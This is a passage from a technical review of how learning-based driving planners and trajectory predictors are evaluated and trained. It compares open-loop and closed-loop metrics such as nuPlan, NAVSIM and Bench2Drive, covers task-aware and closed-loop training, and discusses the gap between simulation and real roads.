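Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found a sharper conflict between open-loop and closed-loop scores in nuPlan. The open-loop score in this table measures how closely a planned path follows the human driver's over eight seconds. The closed-loop score comes from simulated drives in reactive traffic. Both run from 0 to 100.

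| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | rule-based | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | both | 84 | 92 |

Without PDM-Hybrid, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.77. In one scene, the IDM planner stayed safely on the road but got a lower open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human driver. PDM-Open, the small network that uses only the centreline and the car's own motion, chose the human driver's lane, but in the simulation it extrapolated its own small errors until the car left the road.

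PDM-Hybrid takes the first two seconds of its path from PDM-Closed and uses a network to correct the rest. The correction raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84, but the car drove exactly as it did with PDM-Closed, because nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a path. When the network corrected the whole path, the closed-loop score fell to 58. Dauner and colleagues conclude that a planner doesn't need accurate long forecasts of the car's own path to drive well.

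That conclusion doesn't apply to forecasts of other road users. A planner may need a forecast of where a pedestrian will be in four seconds to choose what to do now, even if the controller executes only the start of the plan. PDM-Closed checks its candidate paths against constant-velocity forecasts, and its closed-loop score fell from 92 to 86 without them. This shows that even a crude forecast helps, but not whether a more accurate one would help more.

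### Scoring well without seeing the road

AD-MLP, a small network that receives only the car's own motion and no camera or lidar data, matched the lowest displacement errors on the nuScenes dataset. *NAVSIM* (2024) gives two reasons for this result. About 75% of nuScenes scenes involve simple straight driving, in which a car mostly continues as before. Many models tested on nuScenes also receive a direction command taken from the end of the human driver's path, which reveals part of the path they have to predict.

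The car's speed and acceleration can also reveal what the human driver saw. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the driver has started braking at 2 m/s² for a pedestrian 25 metres ahead. If the braking continues, the car will cover

$$10\times3-\tfrac{1}{2}\times2\times3^2=21\text{ metres}$$

in the next three seconds. A model can forecast this from the speed and acceleration alone, without detecting the pedestrian. In closed loop, no human brakes first. The model receives a steady speed of 10 m/s, forecasts 30 metres in three seconds, and hits the pedestrian.

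Similarly, researchers in the nuPlan study took a version of PDM-Open that did not use the centreline and added two seconds of the car's past motion to its input. Its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its closed-loop score fell from 51 to 38.

This shortcut does much less harm when a model predicts other drivers. Another driver's braking is evidence of what that driver will do next, and the driver will still brake in closed loop. The shortcut fails when a model forecasts the motion of the car it controls, because the model has to start the braking itself.

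### NAVSIM's score

NAVSIM, a benchmark that Dauner and others released in 2024, scores a planned path by short simulation instead of by its distance from the human driver's path. The model plans one four-second path from real sensor data. A controller then steers a simulated car along this path at ten steps a second, while the other road users move as they did in the recording. *FlowR2A* (2026) describes this as closed-loop simulation because a controller tracks the path. But the model never plans again, as *S2Planner* (2026) points out, so the test doesn't show how the model would respond to the results of its own driving.

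The score for one scene is

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC (at-fault collisions), DAC (staying within the drivable area), TTC (time to collision) and C (comfort) work much as they do in nuPlan's score. EP measures progress along the route as a share of the progress PDM-Closed estimates it could safely make, rather than as a share of the human driver's progress.

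Suppose PDM-Closed could cover 30 metres in a scene and the model's path covers 24, so EP is 0.8. If the path passes every other test, the score is (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If it comes too close to the car in front and fails the time-to-collision test, the score falls to 0.5. If it hits a cyclist, the score is 0. The human driver's path isn't used in the calculation, so overtaking a parked van with more room than the human driver left doesn't lower the score.

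A car that stays still can score 7/12, or 0.58, if it passes the other tests. Its full nuPlan score would be 0, because that score requires a minimum amount of progress.

*S2Planner* warns against applying the formula to averages over a whole dataset. UniAD, a camera-only driving model, has a published NAVSIM score of 83.4 out of 100, but applying the formula to its average sub-scores gives 79.3. The published score is higher, probably because models tend to fail several tests in the same scene, and a scene can't score below 0.

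The benchmark also leaves out scenes in which a car could score above 0.8 by keeping its speed and heading, and scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8. This filtering lowered the average score for constant velocity from 79 to 22 and raised the human average from 91 to 95. In the remaining scenes, a network that received only the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command scored 65.6, compared with about 84 for models with cameras. It still averaged 93 for avoiding collisions, so in most scenes a model can avoid hitting other traffic without detecting it.

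The researchers ran 151 planners through 396 nuPlan scenes to test whether the NAVSIM score tracks driving. For all five types of planner, it correlated more strongly with closed-loop driving than nuPlan's displacement-based score did. Some of this agreement arose because the NAVSIM score is a faster version of nuPlan's closed-loop score and because most of the closed-loop drives, like NAVSIM, used replayed traffic.

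The score may have little room left to separate the best models. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6, almost equal to the human driver's 94.8. The score is also of little use for judging smoothness, since nearly every model gets close to 100 for comfort, and it doesn't include fuel efficiency, as *NAVSIM* acknowledges.

### NAVSIM compared with Bench2Drive

A stronger test is whether the NAVSIM score also tracks driving in a different simulator. Researchers at Bosch tested this in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, using results for Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in CARLA and traffic that reacts to the car. Its driving score averages, over $n$ routes, the percentage of each route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction:

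$$\text{DS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}RC_i\prod_j p_j^{(i)}$$

The penalty factor $p$ is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 90% of a route and hits one vehicle scores 54.

The researchers didn't run any new drives. They collected published results, beginning with displacement error for seven driving models:

| Model | Displacement error (m) | Driving score |
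|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.8 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 39.4 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.9 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.9 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.9 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.6 |

The study reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the figures in its table give −0.14. Neither value is statistically significant, because with seven models a correlation must exceed about 0.79 in absolute value. The weak negative correlation also depends on one model, TCP, which has by far the largest error and the lowest driving score. Without TCP, the correlation is +0.37.

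The NAVSIM score did much better. The comparison covers eight models, including the one from *SparseDriveV2* (2026):

| Model | Avoiding collisions (NC) | Progress (EP) | NAVSIM score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
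| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation with the driving score is 0.90 for the NAVSIM score, 0.83 for progress alone and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. The two tables contain different models and use different rules for the driving score, so the correlations of −0.14 and 0.90 aren't directly comparable. UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both tables. Among these three, the models with larger displacement errors drove better, while the NAVSIM score ranked all three in the same order as the driving score.

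With only eight models, the 0.90 correlation has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.98, so the link is probably real but could be considerably weaker than 0.90. The models also differ in their image networks, sensors and training data, unlike the single family of models in Waymo's study, so the comparison can't show that raising a particular model's NAVSIM score would make that model drive better.

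The researchers also propose a shorter score, NC × DAC × EP, and report that it has the same rank correlation, 0.90. The correlations had to match because both scores rank these eight models in the same order.

### Progress and the penalty for driving slowly

The Bosch researchers attribute the strong result for progress partly to Bench2Drive's penalties for slowness. Under one version of the rules, each slow-driving infraction multiplies the score by 0.7. A car that completes its route safely but has two such infractions scores 49, which is lower than the 60 given to a car that hits another vehicle but otherwise drives perfectly. If the study had used these rules, progress would predict the driving score partly because slow driving lowers that score so much.

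According to the study, however, the comparison with NAVSIM used the other version of the rules, which leaves slow driving out of the driving score and relaxes the time limit. *DriveDPO* (2025) also lists driving efficiency as a separate Bench2Drive measure. The penalty for slow driving therefore can't have directly produced the 0.83 correlation, unless some of the published scores used the stricter rules.

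Four models have published scores under both sets of rules, and their scores are 3 to 8 points higher under the relaxed rules. That increase is enough to change the order of similar models, as VAD scores slightly higher than UniAD under the stricter rules but slightly lower under the relaxed ones. The increase is small compared with the 43 points between the best and worst of the eight models in the NAVSIM comparison.

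The penalty also doesn't explain the study's main example, SafeDrive, which ranks third on the NAVSIM score but fifth on driving. The researchers argue that it drives too cautiously and loses points for being slow. Yet SafeDrive has the third-highest progress score, ahead of both VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which have better driving scores. Its caution may hurt its driving only in reactive traffic, for example if it waits for a gap that never comes, but the published figures can't confirm this.

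Even under the relaxed rules, the driving score depends on progress, because it starts from the share of the route completed. A car that gets stuck halfway can't score more than 50, however safely it drove. Some of the correlation is therefore between two measures of progress. A better test would compare NAVSIM's progress score with Bench2Drive's collision rate, which the study doesn't report.

Progress may also look like the better predictor because the models' scores for avoiding collisions span only 1.7 points, compared with 12.6 for progress. SafeDrive alone accounts for much of the gap between the two correlations. Without it, they are 0.89 for progress and 0.67 for avoiding collisions. With so few models, the difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that avoiding collisions matters less than making progress.

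### Harder scenes

Displacement error might be more informative if the recorded scenes were harder. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt 15 Beijing intersections in CARLA and used roadside cameras to record the traffic for 800 scenes. The researchers trained five driving models on half of the scenes and tested them on other scenes, both offline and in simulated drives where the other road users replayed their recorded movements.

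| Model | Displacement error (m) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.89 | 62.3 |
| MomAD | 0.98 | 61.0 |
| UniAD | 1.08 | 77.6 |
| TCP | 2.56 | 48.5 |
| AD-MLP | 8.36 | 29.0 |

AD-MLP did well on nuScenes without using camera or lidar data, but here it had both the largest error and the worst driving score. Yu and colleagues conclude that open-loop tests can still be useful if the scenes are complex enough. The rank correlation between error and driving score is −0.70, much closer to the ideal of −1 than in the Bosch comparison, but with only five models it is not statistically significant.

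The correlation comes mostly from the two worst models. The errors of the other three differ by only 19 cm, and UniAD has the largest error of the three but the highest driving score, by 15 points.

### Weighting errors by uncertainty

Another approach is to give more weight to errors in situations where the model is unsure. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, run each input through a network several times, switching off random parts of it each time. If the outputs vary a lot, the model is uncertain, and the error counts for more:

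$$\text{UWE}=\sum_t\beta_t\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[u_i^{\gamma}\,\mathcal{L}_t(a_i,\hat a_i)\big]$$

Here $u_i$ is the variance of the outputs for input $i$, and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is an ordinary error measure that compares the expert's action $a_i$ with the model's action $\hat a_i$. The weight of that measure is $\beta_t$, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly uncertainty affects the weight of each error. Suppose a model makes the same steering error on a straight road and at a junction, but the variance is 0.01 on the straight road and 0.04 at the junction. With $\gamma=1$, the error at the junction counts four times as much.

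Aich and colleagues tested the new measure on 82 versions of the driving model TransFuser, using 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. Its correlation with the driving score was 0.69. Two formulas that had worked well in the 2018 study had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56, and plain FDE did better than both. The NAVSIM score tracked driving less well in CARLA than in nuPlan. The researchers suggest that the score's assumptions about how traffic behaves don't hold in CARLA.

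FDE may have tracked driving fairly well because all 82 versions were based on the same model. Some versions also drove with 10 to 30% of their network randomly switched off, which probably worsened both their forecasts and their driving and so strengthened the correlation. The researchers optimised the weights $\beta_t$, apparently on the same versions they used for the test, so 0.69 may be too favourable.

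They also tried the measure on small remote-controlled cars, where it correlated most strongly with driving in short indoor tests with traffic lights and moving toys. On longer outdoor routes, the unweighted error correlated more strongly with the driving score. Neither experiment involved a predictor of other road users, but the same weighting could be tried on one, since it needs only the predictor's outputs and the recorded paths.

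### Starting from positions the human driver never reached

NAVSIM's second version also tests models in situations away from the human driver's path. The 2018 side-camera results had shown the need for this in an offline test. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's two stages. In the first, a model plans a four-second path from a real recording, and a simulator scores that path in reactive traffic. In the second, the model plans again from several positions near where the human driver was after four seconds. These positions are half a metre apart sideways, up to 2 metres on each side, and 5 metres apart along the road.

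The cameras were never at these positions, so the researchers create the images in advance with Gaussian splatting, a technique that reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from recorded images. The combined score gives more weight to starting positions close to where the model's first path ended:

$$s=s_1\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_2^i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-\hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

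Here $s_1$ is the first-stage score, $s_2^i$ is the score from starting position $x_i$, $\hat x$ is the end of the first path, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.1. Suppose the first path scores 0.9 and ends 0.2 metres from one starting position and 0.3 metres from another, with no others nearby. The weights are 0.82 and 0.64. If the model drives perfectly from the nearer position but crashes from the other, the second-stage score is 0.56 and the combined score is 0.51, whereas the original NAVSIM score would not have reflected the crash.

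Cao and colleagues compared the new score with scores from eight-second closed-loop drives for 83 planners in nuPlan. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.83 for the one-stage version. The share of the variation in closed-loop scores that the offline score accounts for ($R^2$) therefore rose from 0.7 to 0.8. The new test needs an average of 13 plans per scene, while a closed-loop drive needs 80. Preparing the images takes one to two hours of computing per scene, but every model can reuse them.

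The second stage makes a large difference for models that rely on cameras. One such model scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on artificial images from the same positions, so the artificial images themselves barely lowered its score. It scored only 44.2 from the shifted positions. PDM-Closed had the highest total on the March 2026 leaderboard, at 56.6, but did poorly on extended comfort, one of the added comfort tests, scoring only 36 in the first stage and 30 in the second.

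The 83 planners in the correlation study received exact object positions instead of images, so the 0.89 correlation doesn't show how well the offline score tracks driving for models that use cameras. The closed-loop drives also used the same simulator family as the offline score and a similar scoring formula. The researchers don't claim that the score predicts driving on real roads.

A similar test could help evaluate predictors of other road users. Each forecast could start from a scene in which the ego vehicle had already left the human driver's path and the traffic had responded, without running a full drive for every predictor. But the forecasts would then be scored against simulated drivers, which follow the Intelligent Driver Model in NAVSIM's second version, so a predictor could score well by matching that model's behavior instead of real people's.

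## Whether training a predictor for the driving task closes the gap

Developers can train a model, as well as test it, in positions the human driver never reached, but most train only to match recordings. If that is why more accurate predictions don't always lead to better driving, a different kind of training should close the gap. One approach still uses recordings but gives more weight to errors that would change the car's plan. Another puts the model in the situations its own output leads to and trains it to recover.

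### Weighting the training examples

A predictor usually learns by maximising the probability it gives to the paths people took, and every road user counts equally. McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, add a weight $w_n$ for each road user $n$:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\sum_n w_n\log q_\theta(y_n\mid x),\qquad w_n=\max_k\big\|\pi(y)-\pi(\hat y_n^{\,k},\,y_{-n})\big\|_1$$

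Here $q_\theta(y_n\mid x)$ is the probability density that the predictor, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the recorded path $y_n$ given the past motion $x$. The function $\pi$ is the car's controller, which also serves as the planner in this study. It runs once with everyone's recorded paths, $y$, and then again with road user $n$'s path replaced by each sample $\hat y_n^{\,k}$ from the predictor. The weight is the largest resulting change in the controls.

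Suppose two pedestrians both stay on the pavement, and the predictor samples three futures for each. None of the samples for the pedestrian behind the car changes the controls, so that pedestrian's weight is 0. One sample for the pedestrian ahead goes into the road and makes the car brake at 3 m/s², so that pedestrian's weight is 3. Averaging over the samples would give 1. The weight would also be 3 if the pedestrian had really crossed and every sample had kept them on the pavement. The method therefore accounts for missed crossings, which Ivanovic and Pavone's sensitivity weights can fail to do.

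With ten samples for each of 20 pedestrians, the controller has to run 201 times per scene. But the method needs only the controller's output, so it also works with controllers built from hand-written rules.

McAllister and colleagues tested it in CARLA on a 200-metre stretch of road where pedestrians sometimes cross. The car could brake and accelerate but not steer around anyone. They ran 100 drives with each predictor, with pedestrians crossing more often than in training. The first four rows below use the same predictor design with different training. The oracle samples from the true distribution of pedestrian behaviour.

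| Training | Collisions | ADE (m) | Speed (m/s) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians count equally | 11 | 2.09 | 9.97 | 8.92 |
| Weighted by the controller's local sensitivity | 4 | 1.98 | 9.53 | 8.21 |
| Weighted by the largest change in the controls | 1 | 2.14 | 9.46 | 7.89 |
| Trained only to reproduce the controls | 14 | 3.48 | 10.45 | 6.65 |
| Oracle | 2 | 1.58 | 10.54 | 6.80 |

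With the new weights, collisions fell from 11 to 1, while ADE rose by 5 cm. Chance alone would produce such an uneven split about 0.5% of the time, although this was the best of several variants. The sensitivity weights reduced both collisions and ADE, so better driving did not require a less accurate predictor. The difference between four collisions and one could easily be due to chance.

The predictor trained only to reproduce the controls did worst, with the largest error and the most collisions. Its training rewarded forecasting a path correctly only if the controller reacted to that path. McAllister and colleagues also tried taking the weights from a network that learns which pedestrians influence the car's path. With that network's own predictor, collisions fell only from 11 to 9.

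The test covers one road and one kind of conflict. The pedestrians' crossing rules don't depend on the car, so the experiment can't show whether the weights help when people respond to the car.

### Training through the planner

Karkus, Ivanovic and colleagues (2022), in *DiffStack*, pass the planner's errors directly back to the predictor. An ordinary planner picks the candidate path with the lowest cost. A slight change in a forecast usually leaves that choice unchanged, which gives the training algorithm no clue about how to improve the forecast. During training, Karkus and colleagues therefore replace the choice with a probability for each candidate $n$:

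$$p_n=\frac{e^{-\beta C_n}}{\sum_m e^{-\beta C_m}}$$

$C_n$ is the cost of the candidate, and $\beta$ controls how much more likely the planner is to choose lower-cost candidates. If passing costs 1 and waiting costs 2, with $\beta=1$, the probability of passing is 73%. If a slightly different forecast raises the cost of passing to 1.1, the probability falls to 71%. The algorithm can trace that change back to the predictor's parameters and adjust them. In one version, the adjustment raises the probability of the candidate that would have had the lowest cost given what the other road users actually did.

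On nuScenes, this training made forecasts up to 15% more useful for the car's decisions, and planning improved in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. It also worked better than training with Ivanovic and Pavone's weights. However, the predictor forecast the motion of only the vehicle nearest to the ego vehicle, and the planner received the recorded future motion of all the others. The training also used recorded traffic, so it did not account for how other drivers would respond to a new plan.

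A simpler method, which *TIP* (2021) calls task-informed prediction, adds a term for the task to the usual loss:

$$L=L_{\text{accuracy}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{task}}$$

Suppose one predictor has an accuracy loss of 1.0 and a task loss of 2.0, and another has 1.2 and 1.0. With $\alpha=0.1$, the totals are 1.2 and 1.3, so training favours the more accurate predictor. With $\alpha=1$, they are 3.0 and 2.2, so training favours the more useful one. The experiments in *TIP* found such a trade-off between accuracy and usefulness for the task.

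### Training on the model's own drift

Even when recordings are weighted, every forecast still starts from where the human driver was. Two studies from the University of Wuppertal instead trained models from positions the models had driven into themselves. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (Yadav, Bohn and Meisen, 2026) used replayed traffic. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) built on it by adding simulated vehicles that were meant to react. In both studies, the model forecasts the simulated self-driving car's path, and the car follows that forecast directly, so small errors can build up.

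Training starts from a recorded scene, for which the model forecasts several possible ego paths over six seconds. The algorithm takes the path closest to the human driver's and moves the car along it for two seconds. From there, the model forecasts the remaining four seconds, the car moves for another two, and the model forecasts the last two. One recording thus gives three training examples, with the combined loss

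$$L_{reg}=\sum_{n=0}^{N}\lambda_n\sum_{t=nT_{sim}+1}^{T_{pred}}-\log p\big(Y_t\mid\mu_{n,t},\Sigma_{n,t}\big)$$

$Y_t$ is the human driver's position at step $t$, and $\mu_{n,t}$ and $\Sigma_{n,t}$ are the centre and spread of forecast $n$. $T_{sim}$ is the time between forecasts and $T_{pred}$ is the full six seconds, both counted in time steps. Yadav and Meisen set the weights $\lambda_n$ to 1, 0.1 and 0.01.

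The target is always the human driver's path. If the car has drifted half a metre to the left after two seconds, the model learns to steer back to the right. These corrections could teach the car to swerve, but Yadav and colleagues found that the car exceeded the jerk limit less often after closed-loop training (0.10% against 0.44%).

The benefit depended on how often the model replanned. Yadav and Meisen report these collision rates, in per cent, for six-second drives on nuScenes and at a busy intersection in Frankfurt:

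| Time between forecasts | 6 s | 2 s | 1 s | 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, ordinary training | 2.98 | 2.49 | 2.74 | 3.95 |
| nuScenes, closed-loop training | 2.91 | 2.18 | 2.00 | 3.10 |
| Frankfurt, ordinary training | 1.43 | 3.19 | 10.13 | 14.04 |
| Frankfurt, closed-loop training | 1.31 | 1.33 | 2.08 | 5.81 |

With six seconds between forecasts, the car follows a single forecast to the end, and closed-loop training makes little difference. With one second between forecasts, the training cut collisions by 27% on nuScenes and 79% in Frankfurt. It is fairer to compare each model at its best interval, and the nuScenes collision rate then falls by about 20%, from 2.49% to 2.00%. Even after closed-loop training, the collision rates on nuScenes and in Frankfurt rose again when the interval was shortened to half a second. The planners in *Closing the Loop* replan every tenth of a second,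 an interval neither Wuppertal study tested.

All these tests used replayed traffic. In training, Yadav and Meisen had a second network move about half of the other vehicles, each towards a position taken from its recording. They attribute part of the improvement to these vehicles' reactions. *Rectify, Don't Regret* gives the same collision rates for simulated and replayed traffic but interprets them differently, saying that the simulated vehicles mostly copied their recordings instead of reacting. So the training addresses the car's own compounding errors, but there is little evidence that it addresses the dynamics gap.

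### Why the gradients stop between forecasts

A training algorithm improves a model by following gradients, which describe how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. The loss of the second forecast, $L_2$, depends on the parameters $\theta$ in two ways:

$$\frac{dL_2}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial x_1}\,\frac{dx_1}{d\theta}$$

The position $x_1$ is where the car ends up after following the first forecast. The first term improves the second forecast from that position, while the second term changes the first forecast so that the car ends up somewhere else.

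Yadav and colleagues remove the second term. They argue that with this term the model need not learn to recover, because the algorithm can adjust the first forecast until the car arrives somewhere easy to predict from. That adjustment may work only if the car follows the forecast for exactly as long as it did in training.

To test this, they trained models with 1.5, 2 and 3 seconds between forecasts. With the second term, each model had the fewest collisions at its own training interval. Without it, the models also did well at shorter intervals. Yadav and Meisen found that removing the term reduced collisions by 23 to 37% at intervals of 1.5 seconds or less but increased them by 6 to 12% at two seconds or more. They suspect a different cause, that the gradients leak information about the recorded future into later inputs, and the collision rates fit either explanation.

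### Did accuracy fall?

Yadav and colleagues measured collisions and displacement error on three datasets. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training, then for closed-loop training. FDE is the displacement error of a single predicted path after six seconds.

| Dataset | Collisions, one forecast (%) | FDE, one forecast (m) | Collisions, replanning every 0.5 s (%) | FDE, replanning every 0.5 s (m) |
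|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.97, 2.96 | 7.17, 7.17 | 3.95, 3.08 | 8.37, 7.88 |
| DeepScenario | 2.23, 1.90 | 7.50, 6.84 | 4.46, 2.92 | 12.61, 10.93 |
| Argoverse 2 | 1.64, 1.69 | 4.44, 4.75 | 2.84, 2.35 | 8.35, 7.28 |

With one forecast per scene, as on a leaderboard, closed-loop training made no difference on nuScenes but raised the FDE by 7% on Argoverse 2, far more than the variation between training runs. On DeepScenario, it lowered the FDE by 9% but raised the minADE from 1.10 to 1.19 m. Open-loop accuracy therefore fell slightly on some measures, and the safer model could rank lower on a leaderboard.

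When the models replanned every half second, collisions and displacement error fell together on all three datasets. This seems to support Tran and colleagues' view that error measured during the drive is a better guide, but another experiment in Yadav and colleagues' paper counts against it. In that experiment, the training algorithm could switch to whichever path was closest to the recording at each new forecast, instead of staying with one. At two-second intervals, switching gave fewer collisions (1.92% against 2.38%) but a larger FDE (7.60 m against 6.96 m).

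### Training on a driving score

Replacing displacement error with a driving score doesn't close the gap if the model still trains on single plans. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted a published driving model to a new vehicle, using recordings from 13.2 km of city driving. They first trained it to imitate human drivers, then used reinforcement learning to raise its NAVSIM-type score. The open-loop score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but the share of successful closed-loop drives fell from 82.2% to 78.1%, and the collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%.

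Their explanation is that the score covers the whole planned path, while the car follows only the start of it before replanning. Suppose each plan has the car speed up by 0.3 m/s in the first half-second and slow down later. Every plan may score well, but a car that replans every half-second carries out only the speeding up, so after four seconds it is going 2.4 m/s too fast.

Zhu and colleagues then changed the training so that each plan started from the speed and position the previous plan had produced. The camera images still came from the recording, so the team did not have to generate new ones. They also rewarded the model for keeping its initial speed changes close to the human range. The success rate in drives simulated with generated video rose to 95.2%.

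### Predictors of other road users

The Wuppertal and *Beyond the Benchmark* experiments all concern the self-driving car's own path. A short literature search found no study that trains a predictor of other road users in closed loop with a separate planner. *DiffStack* comes closest, but it trains on recorded traffic.

*Plan-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to improve the model that drives the ego vehicle, while a frozen copy of the original model predicts how everyone else reacts. Freezing the copy also prevents the reward from changing those predictions, which would let the model do well in training by predicting that everyone gives way. For the same reason, anyone training a predictor in closed loop would need to simulate the traffic independently of that predictor.

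A more modest step would be to apply McAllister and colleagues' weights to simulated drives in which the ego vehicle makes mistakes. Because their recordings came only from an expert, they suggest adding data from imperfect driving.

### When the planner changes

A predictor trained for one planner may learn to ignore errors that matter to another. If the first planner never changes lanes, for example, training may give almost no weight to a car approaching in the next lane. A planner that does change lanes would then receive poor forecasts of the cars it needs to avoid.

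*TIP* gives some evidence for this objection, because a predictor tuned to one measure of usefulness scored worse on another than a predictor without such tuning. But the experiment changed only the measure, not the whole planner. McAllister and colleagues assume that the controller used in training will also drive the car, and they tested every predictor with the same controller.

The results on gradients suggest that even a smaller change can matter, since some models lost part of their advantage when only the replanning interval changed. Karkus and colleagues also report that their training can compensate for faults they deliberately introduced into the driving stack. This helps while the fault remains, but repairing it could make the car drive worse if the predictor has learned to offset it.

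Keeping an accuracy term in the loss should limit the damage, because the predictor still has to learn something about every road user. A team could also compute the weights with several planners and use the largest weight for each road user. Otherwise, the team would probably have to retrain the predictor whenever the planner changed substantially, then repeat the closed-loop tests with the new predictor and planner.

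## Whether a simulated drive shows what happens on the road

Almost all the closed-loop comparisons of predictors used simulators, because road testing is slow and dangerous. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show that a self-driving system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. But a simulator that is easier to drive in than real traffic can hide failures and give false confidence. If it is harder than real traffic, or inaccurate, engineers can waste effort on faults that exist only in the simulation.

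Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measured this reality gap or tried to reduce it. Only 55 checked their results against a reference in which the traffic scene, the sensing and the control of the vehicle were all real. The reviewers warn that making one part of a simulator more realistic doesn't establish that a test would have the same result on the road.

### What simulators get wrong

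Road users replayed from a recording can't respond when the self-driving car leaves its recorded path, so the simulation "quickly diverges", as Karnchanachari and colleagues write. Suppose a recorded car follows 20 metres behind the self-driving car, both at 15 m/s. If the planner slows the self-driving car to 10 m/s where the human driver stayed at 15 m/s, the recorded car hits it about four seconds later.

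Rule-based vehicles do brake, but those that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) respond only to the vehicle ahead in their own lane, so they can yield too readily or not enough. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) found in *When Planners Meet Reality* that these vehicles leave large gaps and yield early, which makes driving easier for the ego vehicle. But they ignore a car trying to change into their lane, then brake too hard once it is in front of them. *nuPlan-R* shows an IDM vehicle forcing its way through a junction because it doesn't account for the ego vehicle coming from the side.

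Many simulators also give the predictor and planner the exact position of every object, whereas real detections are noisy. If a detector places a parked car 10 cm too far back in one frame and 10 cm too far forward a tenth of a second later, the car appears to move at 2 m/s, and a constant-velocity predictor would place it 12 metres away after six seconds. Tracking software smooths out much of this noise, but not always all of it. Zhu and colleagues found that small position errors turned into apparent motion in one published detector when the cameras ran at a higher frame rate than in training. Another detector scored 0.041 out of 1 for finding vehicles when they moved it to a car with a different set of cameras, and 0.420 after they corrected for the new cameras. A predictor that does well with exact positions may do badly with these errors in its input.

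Finally, a simulated test usually covers little driving. Val14, a widely used set of nuPlan scenes, has 1,090 scenes of 15 seconds each, or about four and a half hours. If a dangerous situation arises once in 1,000 hours, a random sample of that length has less than a 0.5% chance of containing it.

### Changing the simulated traffic

Hagedorn and colleagues measured how much the traffic model matters by running 13 planners in nuPlan twice, first with IDM vehicles and then with vehicles controlled by SMART, a network trained on recorded traffic. Every half second, SMART selects each vehicle's most probable next movement based on the scene. Its vehicles respond to traffic in other lanes, change lanes and sometimes pull over. Over eight seconds, they deviated from the recorded paths by an average of 0.75 m, compared with 9.6 m for IDM vehicles.

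Nearly every planner scored lower in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic, typically by 2 to 5 points out of 100 on Val14, but the order hardly changed. The reinforcement-learning planner CaRL and the rule-based PDM-Closed tied for first at 93 in IDM traffic, and scored 90 and 89 in SMART traffic. On these mostly easy scenes, IDM traffic inflated planners' scores but was still adequate for ranking them.

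The ranking changed much more in dense traffic. In ten scenes that required a lane change among many vehicles, PlanTF, a planner that imitates human drivers, led with 74 in IDM traffic but fell to 42 in SMART traffic. DTPP, a planner that searches a tree of possible futures, fell from 73 to 24. The simple IDM planner moved from fourth place to first, even though its score fell from 63 to 53. With only ten scenes, a single failure can lower a planner's score by up to 10 points, so the exact ranking means little, but drops of 30 to 50 points are harder to attribute to chance.

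A learned traffic model isn't necessarily a neutral judge either. The *nuPlan-R* benchmark uses a different learned model, and both studies tested planners on the same set of 280 hard scenes. In IDM traffic, their scores for the planners below agree to within about a point. In learned traffic, they disagree about which planner is best:

| Planner | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | nuPlan-R traffic |
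|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 | 74 | 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 76 | 72 | 67 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 | 63 | 76 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 | 58 | 73 |
| Recorded human drive | 69 | 64 | 86 |

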